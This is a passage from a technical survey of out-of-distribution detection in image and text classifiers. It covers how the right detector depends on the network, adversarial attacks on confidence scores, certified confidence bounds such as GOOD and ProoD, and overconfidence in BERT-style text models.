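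### Mistakes explain little of the decline

An adversarially trained network makes more mistakes on familiar photos, and misclassified photos are harder to tell from OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues measured this by comparing OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified photos separately. These are AUROCs for three detectors, averaged over the networks and the four kinds of OOD data:

| Detector | Right against wrong answers | Right answers against OOD | Wrong answers against OOD |
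|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM compares statistics of an image's features throughout the network with those of the training data. It is no better than chance at finding the network's mistakes, but it separates OOD images from familiar photos equally well whether or not the network classified those photos correctly. Softmax confidence is good at finding mistakes but often fails to separate them from OOD images.

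For a network with accuracy $a$, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the last two columns:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\, A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Across all detectors, $A_{\text{right}}$ was about 0.10 higher than $A_{\text{wrong}}$. Adversarial training with attack size 5 lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the extra mistakes alone should lower the average AUROC by about 0.02. The actual drop was 0.14, so most of it must come from changes in the features and logits. Krumpl and colleagues report that adversarial training compresses the differences between logits, and the decline is steep for scores based on them.

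Calibration did not predict detection well either. Across all networks, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17. This correlation came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks, where stronger training worsened both calibration and detection.

### The pairing of network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained. The kind of OOD data explained 34%, the network alone 10% and the detector alone 7%. The pairing of network and detector explained 21%, more than their separate effects combined.

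Suppose, for example, that one detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on network A and 0.7 on network B, and another has 0.7 on A and 0.9 on B. Each network and each detector averages 0.8, so knowing only the network or only the detector doesn't help predict the AUROC. All the variation comes from the pairing. In the real data, the pairing explained about a third of the variance once the researchers left out the near OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly.

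The effect can be strong for ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large feature values before computing a score. On wildlife photographs, its FPR@95 was 17% with the original ResNet-50, 40% with a network trained on blends of two photos, 59% with one trained on photos with patches pasted in from others, and 89% with one trained using a modern recipe that includes both. The network trained with that recipe had the highest accuracy of all 56, at 80.9%. Its features vary less and are more often close to zero, so it no longer produces the large values that ReAct relies on.

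*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) independently traced a decline in detection to this family of recipes. Changing the problematic image alterations improved detection and kept accuracy high, which is evidence that they caused at least part of the decline Krumpl and colleagues observed.

Distance scores and GRAM were more robust to such changes. Krumpl and colleagues recommend them for networks trained in unusual ways, and recommend testing any new detector on several networks. A smaller check with four vision transformers gave similar results, but Krumpl and colleagues tuned some detectors on held-out OOD images, which a user may not have.

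### Feature geometry as a guide to the detector

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether it is possible to predict which detectors will suit a network. They varied the training, the architecture and the familiar data. Their main networks were VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on other images. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with either its 100 classes or 20 broader ones) and Tiny ImageNet.

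The three training methods train a network to estimate how reliable its predictions are. ConfidNet adds a component that predicts confidence. DeVries and Taylor's method gives the network hints about the correct label in exchange for a penalty, and Deep Gamblers adds an option to abstain. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on how well they separate OOD images from familiar ones, using only the familiar images that were classified correctly.

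Softmax-type scores were best at finding mistakes on familiar images. In the convolutional networks, logit scores such as the energy did best on near out-of-distribution (OOD) images, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images grew less familiar. In the transformers, the best scores often measured the error in reconstructing an input's features from a few main directions of variation.

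These differences correlated with the geometry of the features, in particular how tightly each class clusters around one point and how well these points align with the classifier's weights. Networks with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. The link remained after controlling for performance on familiar data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measurements of this geometry to shortlist detectors for networks of another architecture, ResNet-18, without any OOD images for those networks. The shortlist contains about eight of the 22 scores. The table shows how far the best shortlisted score fell short of the best of all 22, in units of the study's error measure. CTM, which compares an input's features with the typical features of a class, was the best single choice.

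| Choice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random list of the same length | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| List chosen by geometry | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The main result, a reduction of 55 to 80%, compares the last row with the first. But it is measured as if the user knew which score on the list is best, so even a random list does better than a fixed choice. On near OOD images, a random list achieves over half of the improvement. Using the geometry still helps somewhat for closely related convolutional networks, but on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random lists did about as well as lists based on the geometry.

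Both comparisons found that the best detector depends on how the network represents its inputs, and that accuracy on familiar data is not enough to identify it. Both also found that softmax confidence is better suited to finding mistakes than to finding unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor calibration error predicts how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier show that a more detailed description of the features sometimes can. Their study does not include adversarial or supervised contrastive training, so it cannot explain why the supervised contrastive network did so poorly in the larger comparison.

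### Contrastively trained image-text models

Models such as CLIP apply contrastive training to images and captions. As Kossen, Collier and colleagues (2023) describe in *Three Towers*, one network turns images into vectors of length 1, and another does the same for texts. The loss is like the instance-based one, except that the matching pair is an image and its caption. To classify an image, one supplies a list of class names and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's.

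In contrastive training, each image's correct caption is always among the texts in the batch, so the model gets no practice in rejecting all of them.

If softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, the model has the same weakness as an ordinary cat-or-dog classifier. With the names "cat" and "dog" and a temperature of 0.01, a photo of an airplane with similarities of 0.20 and 0.15 gets the same confidence, 0.993, as a photo of a cat with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25. The highest similarity would distinguish the two photos.

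Unlike an ordinary classifier, the model can accept new names without retraining. If "airplane" is added to the list and has a similarity of 0.30 to the photo, it gets almost all the probability. The airplane was unfamiliar only in the sense that it wasn't on the list, since the model's vast set of captioned training images probably included many airplanes. But adding names requires someone to anticipate what might turn up.

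Kossen and colleagues compared three ways of training contrastive image-text models on a collection of ten billion captioned images. One trained both the image network and the text network from scratch. Another, LiT, used a frozen image classifier as its image network. Their own method trained both networks while aligning them with a frozen classifier. All three were generally good at detecting out-of-distribution images, and theirs was generally better calibrated than LiT.

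The comparison also provides evidence on what features learned from labels leave out. The frozen classifier had trained on ImageNet-21K, whose labels include hundreds of bird species but no car brands. Kossen and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to its features, using ten images per class, and did the same for the contrastive model trained from scratch:

| Task | Features learned from labels | Features learned from captions |
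|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 83% | 53% |
| Car models | 42% | 82% |

The features learned from labels were much better for distinctions that the labels required and much worse for other distinctions. This fits Li and colleagues' argument about cats and dogs. However, the two networks learned from different images, so the contrastive loss may not be the only reason for the difference. Features learned from captions also miss some distinctions, as the result for birds shows.

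Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used three versions of CLIP to rank their OOD sets by distance from the familiar data. When they compared images with images, the versions largely agreed on the order, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. When they compared images with the names of the familiar classes, the order depended on the version, so they never relied on that measure alone. A detector that thresholds similarity to the closest class name makes the same kind of comparison. The instability suggests that results from one image-text model may not carry over to another, although it was found in the order of whole datasets, not individual images. They also warn that CLIP may be less reliable for the fine distinctions typical of near OOD images, such as those between aircraft variants or flower species.

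## Attacks on detectors and certified limits on confidence

An AUROC on a fixed OOD set is an average over the images in that set, but an attacker can send other images. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 images altered to raise the classifier's confidence as much as possible. Each pixel value changed by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible. The AUROC of an ordinary network fell from 0.843 to 0.130. With outlier exposure it fell from 0.924 to 0.110, so outlier exposure helped only on the unaltered images.

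A test set includes only one point for each image, but an attacker can change all 3,072 pixel values at once. Many tiny pixel changes that push the logits in the same direction add up to a large shift in them.

Attackers can have different aims, which the cat-or-dog classifier illustrates:

- Raising the confidence on an OOD input gets the airplane past the detector as a dog.
- Lowering the confidence on a familiar input gets a clear photo of a dog rejected. Enough such photos can overwhelm the people who check rejected inputs.
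- Changing the predicted class turns a cat into a dog.

Ordinary adversarial training defends against attacks that change a network's predicted class. An attack can also change the network's confidence without changing the class, so a network whose predicted classes stay the same under attack may still have confidence scores that are easy to manipulate.

### Attacks on familiarity scores

Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the two attacks on confidence using their Tiny ImageNet network, whose highest logit separated known from novel classes with an AUROC of 0.83. They raised the highest logit of novel images or lowered that of familiar ones, either in one step or in many small steps. The AUROC after each attack was:

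| Attack | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the score of novel images | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Lowering the score of familiar images | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The one-step attack on familiar images could change each pixel value by up to 0.04, and the other three attacks could change it by up to 0.07. With many steps, either attack reversed the ranking almost completely. Raising a score is easier than lowering one because only one logit has to go up. To lower the highest logit, an attacker must also keep every other logit from taking its place.

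These attackers knew which images were novel. When Enevoldsen and colleagues instead raised the scores of all images, the AUROC did not fall much, because the scores of familiar images rose too. But the median score rose above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so a detector with a threshold chosen before the attack would have accepted many novel images. Lowering all scores did destroy the ranking, because the scores of familiar images fell more than those of novel ones.

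### Adversarially trained networks under attacks on confidence

Grabinski and colleagues compared robust networks using attacks designed only to change the label. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) directly attacked the confidence of 23 robust networks, 15 trained on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

They first give a theoretical reason to expect some protection. Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of class A for some input is $z$. Ordinary training with unlimited data leads the network to output $z$. Now let an attacker shift the output by up to $\beta$ in either direction. If the network outputs $\alpha$, its expected loss is

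$$-z \log(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best output under attack:

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the adversarially trained network outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9. Ledda and colleagues conclude that this lower confidence will make it harder for an attacker to push the confidence up to a given level. But the same attacker can still raise the output from 0.82 to 0.92, above the ordinary network's unattacked 0.9. The theorem does not bound confidence under attack. It also takes $\beta$ as given, although $\beta$ depends on the trained network, and it does not cover OOD inputs.

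Attacks that lower confidence are more closely linked to the label. With two classes, the network is least certain exactly at the boundary between them, so an attacker who cannot move an input to the boundary cannot make the network completely unsure.

Ledda and colleagues measured the effect with the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero for a fully confident prediction and $\log K$ for a uniform one. For each of 8,000 test images per dataset, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could reach. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The average gap between the two extremes ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where it is 6.91. These figures exclude one CIFAR-10 network whose gradients are known to make this kind of attack unreliable.

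A network's resistance to label changes only roughly predicted the size of its gap. The CIFAR-10 network with the widest gap kept the right label on 64% of attacked images, while the one with the narrowest gap kept it on only 52%. The latter's confidence was stable partly because it was always low, about 39 percentage points below its accuracy.

For six of the CIFAR-10 networks, Ledda and colleagues also raised the confidence on OOD images. They used pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 classes, and handwritten digits. With entropy as the detection score, the AUROCs were:

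| Networks | Unseen classes, unchanged | Unseen classes, attacked | Digits, unchanged | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the six | 0.82–0.84 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.54–0.75 |
| The sixth | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five of the six networks kept part of their ability to detect unseen classes, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues' ordinary network lost all of it under changes less than a third as large. Protection against label changes therefore carries over to some extent, but not reliably. The sixth network kept the right label nearly as often as the others (64% of the time, against 66 to 71%) and was the best of the six on unaltered images of both kinds, yet the attack pushed its detection of unseen classes well below chance. Most of these networks were also surprisingly poor at detecting unaltered digits.

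### CADet

Contrastive features can also be used to detect attacks. *CADet*, a detector by Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), looks for both unseen classes and adversarial changes, without labels or examples of either. It uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an instance-based contrastive loss.

For each test image, CADet makes 50 views by cropping and flipping. It computes the average similarity $m_{\text{in}}$ among those views, and their average similarity $m_{\text{out}}$ to views of 300 held-out familiar images. The score is

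$$m_{\text{in}} + \gamma\, m_{\text{out}}$$

where $\gamma$ gives both terms the same variance on a further 2,000 familiar images. Training taught the network to match views of the same image, and it should do this less well on images unlike the training data.

The two terms respond to different problems. Adversarial changes lowered mainly $m_{\text{in}}$, from 0.972 to about 0.95. Unseen classes lowered mainly $m_{\text{out}}$, from 0.321 to 0.296 for photographs of plants and to 0.275 for ImageNet-O, a set designed to be hard for ImageNet detectors. The AUROCs were as follows, with the last column averaged over three attacks:

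| Detector | Plants | ImageNet-O | Attacked familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.886 | 0.561 | not given |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.895 | 0.802 | not given |
| CADet, features learned from labels | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| CADet, contrastive features | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.961 |

Contrastive features helped greatly in detecting attacked images and somewhat in detecting ImageNet-O images, but they made detection of plant images worse. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect this is because the plant images have backgrounds similar to those in ImageNet photographs, and contrastive features capture backgrounds in detail.

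The 0.961 is seriously limited because none of the attacks was adaptive. They tried to change the label given by a separate, ordinary ResNet-50, without using CADet's network or trying to keep CADet's score high. An attacker who knew about CADet could add its score to the attack's objective, since the similarities between views depend smoothly on the pixels. More recent detectors also aim to cover several kinds of failure with one score. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) compares activations throughout a network with those typical of the predicted class. It notes that attackers can evade older detectors that filter an image and check whether the prediction changes.

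### What an adaptive attack does to a consistency score

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026), Kalita and Singh tested a detector of that older type against both kinds of attacker. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees, blurring it or adding faint noise. Their consistency score is high if the label stays the same and the confidence hardly changes.

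The score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83 under a standard attack on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Softmax confidence reached only 0.37, because the attack makes the network assign high confidence to a wrong class. Even so, a slight blur can undo the wrong prediction.

Kalita and Singh then attacked four of the networks with full knowledge of the detector. The attacker maximised

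$$L(x', y) - \lambda\, I(x')$$

where $L$ is the loss on the correct class $y$ and $I$ measures how much the six alterations change the prediction. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on looking stable.

| Allowed change | $\lambda$ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, attacked against clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
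| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With $\lambda = 5$ the detector fails completely, since attacked images look more stable than clean ones. But the attack also fails, because 94% of the images at 4/255 kept their label. The middle setting, $\lambda = 1$, is more worrying because at 8/255, 86% of attacks succeeded while the detector was not far above chance. Kalita and Singh tried only this one objective, and a better one might improve the attacker's trade-off between changing the label and evading the detector.

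The experiments did not include attacks on OOD images. The trade-off could be easier for an attacker on those images, because the attacker would not have to move them out of a correct class. The score also did not help detect unaltered OOD images. On house numbers, its AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.890 for softmax confidence.

The paper also offers a guarantee of a limited kind. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits, and $\Delta$ the change that an alteration causes in the vector of logits. The label can change only if

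$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

because the top logit has to fall and another has to rise by a total of at least $\gamma$. Measuring $\sqrt{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ on other images from the same source gives a threshold for $\gamma$, above which one can certify that the label will survive. At a permitted error rate of 5%, this certified 23% of images. The guarantee covers the six mild alterations and holds on average over images. It offers no protection against someone who searches for the worst change.

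### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, but an attack can also fail because it was too weak. This problem is especially severe on OOD inputs, because training a network to have low confidence on them can make its output completely flat around an image. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even if the network is highly confident just outside the flat region.

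Meinke and colleagues therefore used several attacks, including one that needs no gradients, from many starting points. They found ACET and ATOM much less robust than Chen and colleagues had reported. They then retrained models with both methods on CIFAR-10, using new outliers and a change limit of 0.01. On attacked CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 0.04 for ACET and 0.22 for ATOM. Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured 0.745 for ACET at the same limit, but with a different network and different outliers. Meinke and colleagues also found that training succeeded in some runs but gave almost no robustness in others.

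### Bounding confidence with intervals

A certificate avoids this uncertainty by proving that no permitted change can raise the confidence above some value. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute it by interval bound propagation. They start with the range of each pixel, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and pass the ranges through the network. For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, followed by ReLU, the new upper and lower limits are

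$$\overline{h}' = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_+ \overline{h} + W_- \underline{h} + b\bigr), \qquad \underline{h}' = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_+ \underline{h} + W_- \overline{h} + b\bigr)$$

Here $W_+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones. An upper limit uses the highest input values for positive weights and the lowest for negative weights.

At the last layer, the same rule gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on the difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$. Since $p_k = 1/\sum_l e^{z_l - z_k}$, the confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is at most

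$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 0.23.

The limit is always valid but can be loose. For example, a network might have a single input pixel $x$ of 0.5 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, two hidden units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x - 0.1$, and a logit gap of $2h_1 - 2h_2$. The gap is 0.2 for every $x$, which gives a confidence of 0.55. The intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 for $h_1$ and 0.3 to 0.5 for $h_2$, so the method allows a gap of $2 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ and a confidence of 0.65. The limit is loose because the method bounds each unit separately, even though $h_1$ cannot be at its highest while $h_2$ is at its lowest.

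This looseness compounds with depth. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to 3, an interval can triple in width at every layer. A pixel range of 0.02 can then grow to about 5 after five layers and to almost eight million after 18, which is too wide for the method to prove anything useful about an ordinary network.

### GOOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), makes the network easier to certify by including the bound in the loss. For an outlier whose largest logit-difference limit is $u$, the added loss is

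$$\log\Bigl(\frac{u^2}{2} + 1\Bigr)$$

The logarithm is needed because the limits are huge early in training. A limit of 1,000 adds only about 13 to the loss, whereas its square would be far larger than the classification term. Training also increases $\epsilon$ and the weight of this loss gradually, because otherwise the network collapses to uniform predictions for every input.

The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which includes some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Training for a low worst-case bound on confidence for those pictures also lowers confidence on familiar images. A variant of GOOD therefore applies the bound only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds, and trains for low confidence on the rest without considering attacks.

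The guaranteed AUROC uses the proven upper limit as each OOD image's confidence. The true worst case lies between this figure and the result of the strongest attack. For CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as OOD data and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the AUROCs were:

| Training | Accuracy | Unchanged | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
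| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, bound on 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, bound on all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

GOOD is provably better than outlier exposure in the worst case, because its guaranteed detection performance is far above what outlier exposure achieved under attack, but it is worse at detecting unchanged images. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the 80% variant guarantees that confidence stays below 22.7% throughout the neighbourhood. Complete uncertainty would be 10%.

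The guarantees are much stronger when the familiar data differ clearly from the outliers. A network that classifies house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-100 with $\epsilon = 0.03$, and its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

A detector's average result can be much better than its guaranteed one. A digit classifier trained with GOOD, which had never seen a letter, had a mean confidence of only 27% on handwritten letters, compared with 92% for an ordinary network and 88% for one trained with outlier exposure. Its AUROC was 0.990, but attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.3 lowered this to 0.538, and the guaranteed AUROC for changes of that size was 0.033.

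GOOD takes a lot of computation to train and is hard to scale. On CIFAR-10, training took 900 passes through the data, starting from an already trained network. The bounds loosen with depth, so the network has only a few layers, and its 90% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and got less than 25% accuracy.

### ProoD

Meinke and colleagues' own classifier, ProoD, moves the certification into a separate network. It is the classifier described earlier in which the output $g(x)$ of a small second network gives the probability $s(x) = \sigma(g(x))$ that an input is familiar. However certain the main classifier is, the confidence near an image $x$ is at most

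$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} s(x')$$

Interval propagation now has to bound only a single number, $g$, instead of every difference between logits. If it shows that $g$ stays below −2, then $s$ stays below 0.12, and with ten classes the confidence stays below 0.21. The bound does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier can have any architecture.

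The second network is trained first, using ordinary familiar images and the upper bound on $g$ around outliers. It then stays fixed while the classifier trains with outlier exposure. Detection of unchanged OOD images relies mostly on the classifier's own low confidence, while the second network limits how much an attack can raise confidence on them.

Because this network is cautious, $s$ is often low on familiar images too. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant to $g$, which weakens the certificate. With the constant they chose for CIFAR-10, which is 3, the limit of −2 becomes 1, and the bound on confidence rises from 0.21 to 0.76. They obtained these AUROCs with $\epsilon = 0.01$:

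| Familiar data | OOD data | Unchanged | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Nine kinds of animal | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Nine kinds of animal | Cars | 0.999 | 0.662 | 0.657 |

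The attacked and guaranteed figures are nearly equal, so a stronger attack or a tighter proof couldn't change them much. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, the same as with ordinary training. The main drawback is training time. On one graphics card, the second network took about 16 hours to train for CIFAR and 44 hours for the animal photographs, while the CIFAR classifier took little more than four. The second network takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for a GOOD network.

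### Small neighbourhoods

Each of these certificates applies only to one image and small changes to it. For a picture of a chimpanzee, the calculation covers every version whose pixel values differ from the original by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Another picture of a chimpanzee, or the same one shifted by a few pixels, usually differs by much more than that and needs its own calculation, which may give a bound near 100%. The guaranteed AUROC summarises these calculations for the images in a test set and is not a guarantee for unfamiliar images in general.

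Widening the neighbourhood would not solve this. The intervals grow with $\epsilon$, and a large enough neighbourhood would also contain familiar images, on which the classifier should be confident. The certificates from GOOD and ProoD also do not protect against the other two attacks, in which an attacker lowers the classifier's confidence on a photo of a dog or makes it label a cat as a dog. ProoD can, however, be combined with a classifier that has had ordinary adversarial training.

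Even for OOD images, the guarantees are too weak to support a practical threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that no method they tested, including their own, gave a useful bound on FPR@95 under attack.

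## Experiments on text classifiers

Attacks on images shift thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, but changing even one word can change the meaning of a sentence. Overconfidence is as common with text as with images. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. One was a small convolutional network, and the other was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned on the posts. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%), but its calibration error was higher (9.5% against 4.0%). It also gave confident answers to posts on the five topics left out of the training posts.

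### Deleting words until a question is meaningless

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, created unfamiliar text by a method they call input reduction. They define the importance of word $x_i$ as the drop in the model's confidence in its answer $y$ when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

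The method repeatedly removes the least important word and recomputes the importance of the rest, as long as the model's answer stays the same. The researchers also tried several deletions in parallel at each step to find shorter inputs.

In one example, the model was given a passage in which John Jacob Astor gave Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was what Tesla spent the money on, and the model answered with the experiments at a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction deleted every word of the question except "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

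Another question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage named a practice site for each of two teams. Removing "Broncos" first made it impossible to tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence in where the answer begins rose from 0.90 to 0.92. It stayed above 0.9 until "Where" was deleted five steps later, when it fell to 0.40.

Like the cat-or-dog classifier, these models cannot decline to answer, because they have to mark some part of the passage. The passage also stays intact, and the model may be choosing whichever part looks most like an answer. That would explain the result but would not make the confidence any more justified.

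Models saved after earlier passes through the data behaved similarly, so overfitting late in training doesn't seem to be the cause. The fault also isn't limited to one network, since a model with a different architecture made the same prediction 81% of the time when Feng and colleagues gave it reduced sentence pairs.

### Training on the reduced inputs

To repair the models, Feng and colleagues reduced all the training examples, then fine-tuned each model to give the correct answer a high probability on full inputs and to make high-entropy predictions on reduced ones. This is close to low-confidence adversarial training, except that they searched for the reduced inputs once, before fine-tuning, rather than at every training step.

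To test the repair, the researchers reduced inputs again and asked people to answer from what was left. The table covers questions about a passage, questions about a picture, and pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second. The word counts for sentence pairs also include pairs in which the first does not imply the second.

| Task | Words left, before repair | Words left, after | People's accuracy, full input | Reduced, before repair | Reduced, after |
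|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | 2.3 | 5.0 | 81% | 32% | 52% |
| Picture questions | 2.3 | 2.9 | 76% | 41% | 52% |
| Sentence pairs | 1.5 | 2.2 | 76% | 28% | 32% |

The models' accuracy on full inputs hardly changed. Fine-tuning on inputs with randomly deleted words gave no such improvement, so the search for training inputs mattered. It also mattered in the comparison between ACET, which searched near noise images, and CEDA, which did not search.

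After the repair, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.91, which was the confidence on "did". A person could at least answer the longer remainder, and 0.52 is lower than the 0.78 that the original model gave to the full question.

Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples for Alleviating Pathology of Language Model*, address the same fault by changing the model's features. They trace the overconfidence to where the features of altered sentences lie relative to those of the original. They use word importance to make matching and non-matching versions of each sentence, then apply a contrastive loss that pulls the matching versions towards the original and pushes the non-matching ones away. Adversarial examples indicate the direction in which the features should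 move. Zhan and colleagues report less overconfidence, with slightly worse performance on familiar text. Since the method combines contrastive and adversarial training, one cannot attribute its overall result to either alone.

### Changes without a natural size

Replacing one word can turn an unfavourable film review into a favourable one, as *CLINE* (2021) points out, whereas changing each pixel of a cat picture by at most 0.01 usually leaves it a picture of a cat. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, which is wrong if the change reverses the meaning. *CLINE* reports that making language models more robust to attacks lowered their performance on sentences whose meaning had changed. Its own contrastive method trains on both changes that preserve meaning and changes that alter it, and improved accuracy by 1.6 points on sentences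 with changed meaning and by 0.5 points on attacked ones. These tests did not measure confidence on unfamiliar text.

Many methods avoid the problem by searching among word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. These can change by any amount, although most of the resulting vectors correspond to no actual word. Kong and colleagues start from the embeddings $x$ of a training text and look for the worst point at a fixed distance:

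$$\max_{\lVert u - x \rVert_\infty = \delta} L\bigl(f_w(u),\, y\bigr)$$

Training then raises the entropy of the model's output at $u$. Because $u$ represents unfamiliar text, it must lie at exactly the distance $\delta$, not just within it. A second part of the method moves each text slightly towards another and blends their labels, which mainly improves calibration on familiar text.

Their measure depends directly on the model's confidence. The detector flags a text as OOD if the confidence is below a threshold, and its F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are OOD with the share of OOD texts that are flagged. The researchers average this score over thresholds up to 0.5. Unlike AUROC, this average is low for a model that has 90% confidence on unfamiliar text, even if it has 99% confidence on familiar text. The table includes virtual adversarial training, which resembles ordinary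 adversarial training in that it keeps predictions steady under the worst small change.

| Familiar text | OOD text | Ordinary BERT | Virtual adversarial | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | Film reviews | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Scientific articles | News | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Yahoo questions | Yelp reviews | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
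| 100 scientific fields | 34 other fields | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 8 kinds of Yahoo question | 2 other kinds | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Keeping predictions steady helped somewhat on text from another source but not on unseen classes. The full method helped everywhere, but it scored 0.10 on unseen newsgroups, so most of those posts still got a confidence above the thresholds.

The low-confidence term accounted for most of the effect on film reviews, where it reached 0.55 without the blending. On unseen newsgroups, the term alone reached only 0.06, and the blending alone reached up to 0.08. The result also depends on the distance $\delta$. If $\delta$ is too small, the model becomes unsure about familiar text, and if it is too large, the penalty hardly affects the OOD text. The default of 0.001 doesn't correspond to any identifiable change in wording, so a user can only find a suitable value by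 trial.

### Contrastive losses for pretrained language models

The instance-based loss needs altered copies of each input that keep its meaning, which are harder to make for a sentence than for a photo. Zhou, Liu and Chen therefore used class labels to decide which texts match in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more data, with the classification loss plus one of two contrastive losses.

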